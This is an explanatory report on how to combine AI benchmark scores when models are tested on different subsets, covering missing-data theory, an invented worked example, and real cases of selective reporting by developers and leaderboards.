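# Aggregating AI Benchmark Results When Models Are Tested on Different Subsets

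## What does it mean for benchmark results to be missing, and when does it matter?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it got right. A leaderboard lists many models' scores side by side and often combines each model's scores into one figure so that readers can rank the models. A safety scorecard is the same kind of table for results on matters such as whether a model helps with dangerous requests or deceives its users. Regulators, buyers and journalists use it to compare models or their developers.

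Benchmark results can be arranged in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, in which each cell holds a score or is empty. Most cells are empty. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They had scores for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, so coverage, the share of cells that are filled, was about 1.4%.

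Much of this missing data is harmless, since few people need to know how an obscure model does on an obscure test. But coverage is not much better for famous models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, started from the best-known recent releases and added every model and benchmark that the developers' own documents mentioned. The raw matrix had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of its cells filled. They then merged near-duplicates and kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. The filled cells are also not a random sample, because they over-represent popular models on popular benchmarks.

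Anyone who ranks models with missing scores has to choose how to handle the gaps, and averaging only the available scores is often a bad choice.

### Missing benchmarks and missing tasks

A benchmark result is missing when nobody has published a score for a given model on that benchmark. Less obviously, a published score can itself be incomplete, because many benchmarks are bundles of smaller tasks and a headline score may cover only some of them. Reuel and colleagues therefore trace every score through five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index, the benchmark itself, a split of it, and the scoring metric. In their example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on one split of a benchmark called MATH-500.

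Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found the same problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking formerly hosted by the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard shows a single score for BIG-Bench Hard, a bundle of reasoning tasks. Kearns found that the raw results did not include four of the original tasks, word sorting and multi-step arithmetic among them, for all models. If every model skips the same tasks, the models can still be compared, though on a smaller test than the name suggests. But the scores in the column come from different tests if different models skip different tasks. The reasoning below is about whole cells, but it also applies to the tasks within them.

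### Why cells are empty

Most of the reasons benchmark results are missing are mundane. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and a developer who wants a full set must now run 40 or more per release. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) give other reasons in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*: some benchmarks are too large to run, some systems are private, privacy rules keep some data in-house, niche datasets need a specialist, and errors occur in data collection.

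Scores are often missing because a model and a benchmark were not available at the same time. A benchmark released this year has no scores for a model that its developer shut down last year, and a closed leaderboard has none for models released after it closed. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped in March 2025. Even while it ran, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), it had no scores for proprietary models or for several of the largest open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download). *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), a survey of leaderboards, recounts how the Open LLM Leaderboard replaced tests that had become too easy. After such a change, strong new models may never be scored on the old tests, and old models may never be scored on the new ones. Retiring models from a leaderboard also creates gaps, and the survey passes on a recommendation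 that leaderboards set clear, auditable criteria for doing so.

Some models have no score on a benchmark because the test does not apply to them. A text-only model, for example, has no score to report on a benchmark of questions about images. In medicine, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020) reserves the term "missing data" for data that would be meaningful for the analysis but were not collected. It separates these from data that do not exist, such as measurements after a patient's death. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) gives two examples from AIDS trials. A patient who moves to another city still has an immune-cell count that doctors could have measured, but it is much less clear that such a count exists for a patient who has died. The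 text-only model is closer to the second patient, so an analyst who fills in its image score is making up a number.

Developers may also report selectively, running a test and leaving out the result because they dislike it. Outsiders can't distinguish these missing results from any others.

### Missing from what?

A score is missing only relative to a defined set of scores that someone meant to collect. Clinical statisticians use the term "estimand" for the quantity they want to estimate, and the European Medicines Agency's guideline has trial planners define it before they choose an estimation method. The National Research Council adds that they should define it on the full data, meaning all the data they set out to collect, including any they failed to get. For a leaderboard, the natural estimand is each model's mean score over a fixed list of benchmarks with stated weights.

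Evaluators can choose other quantities to estimate, but they have to say which one they chose. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because a benchmark includes only some of the possible questions, which adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

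The choice of benchmarks also determines which results count as missing. If an evaluator drops a benchmark from the list, the empty cells in its column are no longer gaps. This is fine if the list was settled beforehand, but an evaluator who settles it after seeing the scores can, within limits, pick the winner. The European Medicines Agency similarly warns that changing a clinical trial's estimand (the treatment effect it aims to estimate) during the trial can reduce the trial's credibility.

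### A small invented example

This invented example has three models and three benchmarks, called Easy, Medium and Hard. All scores are percentages, and the target is each model's plain mean over the three benchmarks. The scores in parentheses are also real within the example, but the leaderboard doesn't show them.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | True mean | Available-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
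| A | 95 | 73 | 27 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 88 | 50 | (12) | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| C | 95 | 73 | (5) | 57.7 | 84.0 |

Model A has a score on every benchmark. Model B has no score on Hard because its developer withdrew the model before that benchmark existed. It would have scored 12. Model C's developer tested it on Hard but withheld the score of 5 because it was poor.

The available-case average is the mean of whatever scores a model has. Here it ranks the models C, B, A, when the true order is A, C, B. Model A is the best but comes last because only its average includes the hardest test.

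According to a formula from the National Research Council, the bias of a mean is the average of the observed values minus the average of the missing ones, multiplied by the share that is missing. For B that is (69 − 12) × 1/3, or 19.0 points, and for C it is (84 − 5) × 1/3, or 26.3 points. The bias is therefore small when the missing score is close to the model's other scores or is one of very many, and large when the list is short and the tests differ greatly in difficulty.

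Missing results can also bias an average downward. Suppose evaluators had stopped running Easy on strong models because everyone knew they would score very high on it. A's available-case average would then be 50.0, 15 points too low, even though no one had hidden any results.

### Rubin's three kinds of missingness

The standard way to classify missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), in which he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. His answer depends on what influences that process. Here, R is the pattern of filled and empty cells, O is everything on record (the visible scores, and facts such as release dates), and U is the unseen scores.

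Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the pattern of missing scores is independent of every score, seen or unseen, that is, if P(R | O, U) = P(R). For example, if an evaluator can run only some of the model-benchmark pairs and picks them at random, the missing scores are MCAR. The National Research Council gives a similar example from medicine, in which investigators take an expensive measurement on a random subsample of patients, but it considers MCAR unlikely to hold in many trials. MCAR is probably even rarer on leaderboards, because few evaluators choose at random which pairs to run.

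Researchers sometimes apply the label "missing completely at random" (MCAR) too freely. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with gaps at the level of single questions, classifies slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as MCAR. Rate limits are a fair example, but refusals are not, because they depend on the question's content, and the questions that trigger them are unlikely to be a random sample of the test.

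Scores are missing at random (MAR) if which scores are missing (R) may depend on the recorded data (O) but, given that data, not on the unseen scores (U): P(R | O, U) = P(R | O). Despite the name, MAR gaps can be entirely systematic. Suppose a laboratory runs Hard only on models that scored above 60 on Medium. The Medium scores are on record, and given those scores, whether a model is tested on Hard doesn't depend on its Hard score. The National Research Council describes a blood-pressure trial that worked this way. The protocol moved patients out of the blinded phase if their reading went above 110 at the four- or eight-week visit, so whether their later readings were missing depended on a reading already recorded.

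B's gap is also MAR if the dates explain it. Some statisticians would call a gap that depends only on background facts such as dates "covariate-dependent MCAR", but MAR includes this case. The gap would still be MAR if B's developer had retired B because of its mediocre 50 on Medium, since that score is on record. But if the developer had retired B because it had privately watched B fail at tasks much like those in Hard, the gap would start to depend on B's unseen score of 12 on Hard.

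Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if the pattern of missing scores depends on their unseen values, even after accounting for all the observed data. Model C is a clear example, because its developer saw its score of 5 and withheld it, but would have published a 30.

Statisticians have not always used these terms in the same way. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions MCAR. Rubin wrote instead of data being "observed at random", a condition that, together with MAR, amounts to one version of what people now call MCAR. They also found that later authors disagree about whether MAR describes only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred or every pattern that could have occurred. In one exchange of letters, the statistician Daniel Heitjan counted a dataset without any gaps as MAR, while Peter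 Diggle said it was not, because a different outcome would have produced a gap that depended on the unseen value. The same question arises when a developer would have withheld any bad result but happened to get none. On Heitjan's reading, which is also Rubin's, the published row is MAR. On Diggle's, the reporting process is MNAR even though no score is missing. Heitjan's reading is enough for comparing today's scores, but Diggle's matters when deciding whether to trust the developer's next scorecard.

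### What each kind permits

Under MCAR, available-case averages are unbiased, but any one of them can be far from the true mean. Suppose we remove one of B's three scores at random. B's available-case average is 31.0 if we remove Easy, 50.0 if we remove Medium, and 69.0 if we remove Hard. These average to 50.0, B's true mean, so random removal doesn't favour or harm B in the long run. But a leaderboard shows the result of only one removal, which can be 19 points above or below the true mean.

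*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) uses a simulation to test how missing results affect rankings. The simulation assigned known abilities to ten systems and known difficulties to ten test items, deleted up to 70% of the results, and compared the ranking by simple averages with the true one. It covered 150 combinations of the share of results missing and the spread in item difficulty. When results were missing completely at random, the rank correlation (1 means identical order) never fell below 0.77. When the gaps depended on difficulty, the ranking by simple averages became much less accurate once many results were missing and the items differed a lot in difficulty. The systems and the way results went missing were both artificial, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the small table.

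MAR does not correct the simple average, and B's is still 19 points too high whatever the reason for the gaps. But MAR can make a correction possible. Rubin showed that an analyst who uses likelihood or Bayesian methods, which fit a probability model to all the observed data, may ignore the process that caused the gaps if the data are MAR and the parameters of that process are distinct from those of the scores. The analyst still needs a good model of the scores. As the National Research Council stresses, different models predict different missing values even under MAR, and the analyst cannot verify the choice of model from the observed data.

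When results are missing not at random (MNAR), the reason a score is missing is information about what the score would have been, so an analysis that ignores that reason will generally be wrong.

### Why the visible scores cannot settle the matter

In general, nobody can tell which kind of gap a score matrix has just by looking at it. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is an MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well.

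The proof splits the fitted MNAR model into three factors: how often each pattern of missing values occurs, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed values and the pattern. The data can inform the first two factors, but the third rests on assumption alone because nobody has seen the missing values. Replacing the third factor with one that predicts the missing values from the observed ones, regardless of the pattern, gives a MAR model. This model fits the observed data just as well as the original because the first two factors are unchanged, and it differs only in its predictions for the missing values.

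Models A and C both score 95 on Easy and 73 on Medium, but A scores 27 on Hard and C's Hard score is missing. One analyst assumes that the missing score is MAR and expects it to be near 27. Another assumes that developers withhold scores below 20 and expects a lower score. The second analyst is right, but the seven visible scores can't show this because they are consistent with both assumptions.

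An analyst can test whether gaps are MCAR, but only by assuming that they are at least MAR. Kearns ran a similar check on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 181 of 4,576 models had incomplete results. He found no link between incomplete results and model size, publication date or overall performance, so he dropped the 181 models. That was sensible, since only 4% of models were affected and there was no sign of a pattern, but the check could not rule out that the missing scores' own values affected whether they were missing.

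An analyst can also test MAR against a particular MNAR model, but the result depends on that model being right, which the data cannot confirm. Records of why scores are missing, kept outside the matrix, are more useful evidence. The National Research Council tells trial staff to record why each value is missing and suggests using separate codes for different reasons, to distinguish a missed clinic visit from a patient quitting because the drug was not working. Leaderboards could do the same with "not run", "does not apply", "model withdrawn" and "run but not published". For model C, a reader would learn more from the last code than from any analysis of the visible scores.

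## Do AI developers leave out their unfavourable results?

In the invented example, model C's developer withheld a poor score on Hard. Real developers rarely leave records of whether they have done the same, so most evidence about selective reporting is indirect.

Developers can also select results without leaving a gap in the table. They can leave out some of a benchmark's tasks, so that their model's score covers fewer tasks than other models' scores. Or they can test a model several times, or test several versions of it, and publish only the best result. Suppose B's developer ran Medium five times, got scores from 46 to 54 with an average of 50, and published the 54. Readers of the leaderboard can see that C has no score on Hard, but not that B's score on Medium is the highest of five runs.

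### Developers share few benchmarks

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most popular benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. A score matrix built from these announcements will therefore have many columns that contain scores for only one developer's models.

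This makes models hard to compare, but it doesn't show that anyone hid a bad score. Of the 231 benchmarks in the sample, 28.1% first came out in 2025, too late for some models released that year. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks, about half of them also from 2025, and then tested their own models on them. Rivals may not have had access to these benchmarks or may not have wanted to use them. The sample's definition of a model also includes image, audio and video generators, which need different benchmarks.

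Announcements are also advertisements with limited space. Of the 139 releases, 27 were announced without any benchmarks. Baack and colleagues deliberately excluded model cards and technical papers, where developers may well have published scores missing from their announcements. The researchers think it unlikely that developers announced every benchmark they ran internally, but had no way to see the rest.

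Comparing announcements can give readers reason to suspect that a developer left out unfavourable results. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (2024) noticed that OpenAI's post on GPT-4o gave results for only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's earlier post on Claude 3. He wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four. Someone would have to run GPT-4o on those four benchmarks to find out.

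### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of benchmarks

The closest thing to such a check comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST. On 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI read DeepSeek's own results as showing that V4 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On CAISI's suite of nine benchmarks in five fields, V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says it committed to the suite beforehand rather than choosing benchmarks by their results.

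The figure of two months is CAISI's inference, not DeepSeek's claim. In V4's technical report, DeepSeek (2026) put the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models, which is not so far from CAISI's estimate of eight months. It also called V4 slightly worse than the leading closed models on public agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task with tools. DeepSeek also published results for some tests on which V4 clearly lost. According to *The Gap Closes Again*, a newsletter post on the release, V4 scored 57.9 on a test of factual recall, against 75.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 67.9 on a test of long coding tasks, against 75.1 for GPT-5.4.

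CAISI also did not find that DeepSeek had published false numbers. To check that it had set the model up properly, CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. CAISI got 90%, and DeepSeek reported 90.1%, according to *Model Drop* (another newsletter post). Their results differed more on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets. Most of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek is therefore about which benchmarks should count.

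CAISI's own scores show how much the choice of tests matters. This table compares V4 with Opus 4.6, one of the two models that V4 seemed to match in DeepSeek's results.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | +2 |
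| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | −14 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | −17 |

On the top six benchmarks, V4 averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, so the models look equally good. On the bottom three, V4 averages 40.7% and Opus 4.6 averages 56.3%. Sorting the rows by result guarantees some contrast between the two groups, but here the bottom three account for V4's entire lag, and DeepSeek's report included none of them. Depending on which benchmarks they chose, an evaluator could use accurate scores to argue either that the models are equally good or that V4 is behind.

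The gap between models also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI weighted its five fields equally. V4 did well in mathematics, where three benchmarks share a fifth of the total weight, and badly in cyber and abstract reasoning, where a single benchmark carries the whole fifth. With these weights, V4's nine scores average 63.1% and Opus 4.6's average 70.7%, a gap of nearly 8 points, compared with about 5 in a plain average. CAISI's headline estimate comes from a statistical model inspired by item response theory rather than from averages, but CAISI weighted the fields equally there as well. Equal weighting is reasonable, though someone who cares mostly about mathematics could reasonably choose different weights.

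One of CAISI's charts is itself selective. Its first panel shows benchmarks from DeepSeek's report, on which V4 looks roughly level with American models. The second panel shows only the benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 lagged. The chart doesn't show that V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem, because CAISI calculated it from the whole suite.

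### Other explanations for the lag

Contamination may explain why V4 did well on public tests and badly on private ones. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so that the model's score reflects memory as well as skill. V4's score drops from 74% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, to 44% on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that CAISI rated close to V4 overall, drops further, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may just be a harder test that spreads strong and weak models further apart. Contamination may have raised some of V4's public scores, but it is not needed to explain the lag, because V4 also lagged on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI has since described as public.

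Test set-up is harder to rule out. CAISI ran the agent tasks with one standard agent program and a fixed budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A different program or a larger budget might have suited V4 better. CAISI reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score, which is good evidence that it ran the model correctly on questions and answers, but weak evidence about long agent tasks. It ran both CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench as agent tasks. CAISI also ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full score statistically from that part.

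Private benchmarks protect against contamination, but outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the tests. They also limit what anyone can conclude about DeepSeek's motives. DeepSeek could not have withheld a PortBench score, because it had no access to PortBench, and the ARC-AGI-2 dataset that CAISI used is not public either. There is no sign that DeepSeek ever ran the remaining benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond. The comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks flattered V4, but not that DeepSeek suppressed bad scores.

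CAISI may also be biased, since it belongs to the US government and was judging a Chinese competitor. The news site The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that an index from Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The two disagree about the trend, but both are consistent with an eight-month gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* mentions estimates that the United States leads by about seven months. CAISI also published findings that favour DeepSeek, including that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. If CAISI is biased, the bias is more likely to show in its choice of fields and weights than in the individual scores.

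### The same comparison for GLM-5.2

Two months later CAISI assessed another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI again reproduced the developer's published scores, this time on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026.

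This case is similar in that the published numbers were accurate and a private test gave a less flattering result. The parallel is looser, though, because CAISI did not work out how far behind GLM-5.2 would be on Z.ai's own benchmarks, and Z.ai's claim was about coding, while the comparison with GPT-5.2 was about overall capability. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by about 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, so its lag in coding was not limited to private tests.

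Scores on the assessment's mathematics tests depended partly on set-up. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI had also changed its suite since May. Its table of results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had lagged most, and now included a cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. There may be good reasons for these changes, but a promise to choose benchmarks in advance is easier to trust if the evaluator publishes a dated list each time.

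Z.ai had published no benchmark results on cyber capabilities, on safeguards against misuse, or on agent security (whether attackers can hijack a model that is working with someone's email or documents). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, and that it was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. The results on safeguards were mixed, and GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Z.ai therefore reported nothing in at least two areas where its results would have been favourable, perhaps because it never ran the tests.

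### Accurate scores can still mislead

The research group Epoch AI has tested more systematically whether developers' published scores are accurate. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the reported score on GPQA-Diamond with the score from its own runs. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The largest was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%.

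The developer of one of the eight models, Mistral Large, had not reported a score, so Epoch used another evaluator's result that the developer had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers did report were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. The average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, which is small enough to be chance. Epoch's measurements have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of 4 points in any one score, but it would probably have caught large and widespread inflation.

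The comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer. It also can't detect selective reporting, because an evaluator can only check the accuracy of published scores. In the invented table, C's published scores of 95 and 73 would both pass Epoch's test, but C's available-case average would still be 26.3 points too high. Chan took a similar view in 2024, writing that headline claims in AI press releases are often misleading but specific claims about benchmark scores are almost always correct.

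Chan also described an unfair comparison that used an accurate score. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but the scores it showed for other models came from runs without that prompting. OpenAI also had an accurate score of 87.2% for GPT-4o under the same conditions as the other models, and it used the higher score in its comparison. It disclosed the step-by-step prompting in a caption, though not that the other models had gone without it.

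### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, but OpenAI left out 23, so the score covers 477. OpenAI says that the solutions to the omitted tasks did not reliably pass on its infrastructure or, in a footnote, that the tasks could not run there.

The omitted tasks could change GPT-5's score by a few points. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 tasks, so it solved about 357 of them. On all 500 tasks, it would have scored 71.4% if it had failed all 23 missing ones and 76.0% if it had solved them all. OpenAI's previous model, o3, scored 69.1% with the same tasks left out and would have scored at most 70.6% on all 500. GPT-5 would therefore beat o3 however the two models did on the missing tasks. But a rival that scored 73% on all 500 tasks might be better or worse than GPT-5.

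OpenAI's explanation is believable, because evaluators with nothing to gain have had the same trouble. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need network access. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models. The trouble also predates GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail wrongly depending on the operating system or Python version, and OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to deal with such faults.

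If OpenAI dropped the tasks because the known correct solutions failed, the omission depended on its computers and not on GPT-5's answers. Tasks that fail this way may still be easier or harder than the rest, and scores on 477, 484 and 489 tasks are strictly scores on different tests. But OpenAI named all 23 missing tasks, so anyone with another model's task-level results can rescore that model on the same 477. Developers rarely give outsiders that much information about a missing benchmark.

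### Publishing the best of many versions

The best-documented case of developers testing many versions of a model and publishing few of the results comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected records of about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested unreleased versions under disguised names. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and there were another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

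This raises ratings even if all the versions are equally good. Each rating depends partly on luck, because it depends on who happened to vote on what, and choosing the highest rating also means choosing the luckiest. If the ratings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of 10 is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, and the highest of 27 about 2σ above it. The size of the effect therefore depends mostly on σ.

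Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between their ratings was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise. The intervals were roughly ±21 points, which implies a σ of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be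 rated about 21 points too high.

LMArena's objection to the paper's simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated ratings with an average of 1200, and reported in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The simulated ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 for the first result and 27 for the second, and LMArena says the choice of standard deviation was arbitrary. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the released model, because the luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones.

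Part of the gain can last, though. If the versions really differ in quality, the highest-rated one is probably better at pleasing Arena voters and will stay ahead after fresh votes come in. LMArena sees this as a benefit because the leaderboard helps developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues consider it an unfair advantage because they believe only some developers knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many as LMArena had capacity to test. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena was defending its own product and several of the paper's authors, as they disclosed, worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

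Both sides agree that developers tested unreleased versions and that the public did not see those ratings. LMArena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, and it does not dispute the count of 27 in its reply. It promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes. That would reduce much of the effect of luck, but readers would still not learn how the other versions scored.

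### What would prove selective reporting?

To prove selective reporting, someone has to show that a developer had a result, withheld it, and would have published a better one. The Arena evidence comes closest, because outsiders counted the private versions and LMArena confirms that it doesn't publish their ratings. But Singh and colleagues had no access to those ratings, so they could not check whether Meta released the version that scored highest. LMArena has the records needed to check this. Meta might have chosen a version for other reasons, such as cost or performance on other tests.

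When a developer runs an ordinary benchmark on its own computers, no outside organisation holds such records. Proof would have to come from inside the company, for example from a dated file of results or staff who took part in the decision. A score that disappears between models is weaker evidence. If a developer reported a benchmark for one model and dropped it for the next, and independent testers then found that the new model did worse, selective reporting would be a likely explanation. But the developer might also have dropped the benchmark after learning that its questions had leaked or its answers contained errors.

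A pattern across many releases would be more convincing than a single case. An evaluator could publish a list of benchmarks that every developer was able to run, then test each new model on all of them, whether or not the developer had reported a score. If models consistently did worse against their rivals on the benchmarks their developers left out, chance and test set-up would be unlikely to explain it. CAISI's evaluation of V4 is a single case, and it relied partly on tests that DeepSeek could not have run. A fair count would also have to include omissions like Z.ai's, where the missing results were good.

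Even that study could not distinguish a developer that hid a bad score from one that expected a bad score and never ran the test. Only the first has reported selectively, and the difference matters a great deal for judging a developer's honesty but much less for averaging the scores. If the developer's expectation came from private knowledge of its model, the missing score is MNAR in both cases, and the average of the published scores is too high.

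## What happens when missing results are dropped, skipped, counted as zero or replaced by ranks?

People who run leaderboards rarely know why a score is missing, but they still have to decide how to handle it. Most follow one of four simple rules: drop models or benchmarks that have gaps, average whatever scores each model has, count missing scores as zero, or compare ranks instead of scores. In the invented example, B was never tested on Hard, where it would have scored 12, and C's developer withheld a score of 5. The table shows the averages that the first three rules produce.

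| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 65.0 | 50.0 | 57.7 | A, C, B |
| Drop incomplete models | 65.0 | – | – | A only |
| Drop Hard | 84.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | A and C tie, then B |
| Average the available scores | 65.0 | 69.0 | 84.0 | C, B, A |
| Count missing scores as zero | 65.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | A, C, B |

Only zero-filling puts all three models in the right order, and it does so because the two missing scores happen to be close to zero.

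### Dropping incomplete models

Listwise deletion is the statistical term for dropping every model, or every benchmark, that has an empty cell. If an analyst drops models, the remaining ones have exact averages and are in the correct order, whatever caused the gaps. But in the example only A remains, so there is no other model to compare it with.

Dropping models causes bias when someone uses the remaining ones to describe models in general. The average score on Hard would be 27, but the true average across all three models is 14.7. The estimate is unbiased only if the models with complete results are like a random sample of all the models. The rule also lets the developer of a weak model keep it off the ranking by leaving out a single score, which may look better than coming last.

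Dropping models with missing results loses little data when almost every model has taken almost every test. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the models behind search engines, ranks only models that have results on every task in the selected range. This rule excludes none of its 55 models, since they all have results on all 551 tasks. Kearns likewise lost only 4% of the Open LLM Leaderboard's models by dropping the incomplete ones.

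Dropping incomplete models and benchmarks loses much more data when the results were published separately by many developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried various minimum numbers of scores that a model or benchmark needed to stay in their matrix. They had to apply each pair of minimums repeatedly, because removing a benchmark takes a score away from every model tested on it. Some of those models then fall below their own minimum and must also be removed, which can push more benchmarks below theirs.

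| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw matrix | Raw matrix | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |

The last row keeps 41 of the 188 models and less than a third of the scores, and more than half of the remaining cells are still empty. For one analysis, Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed blocks with no gaps, which they took from the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. A complete block with four benchmarks had 42 models, one with seven had 11, and one with 13 had only 6. That last block contains 78 scores, or 3% of the 2,604 in the matrix.

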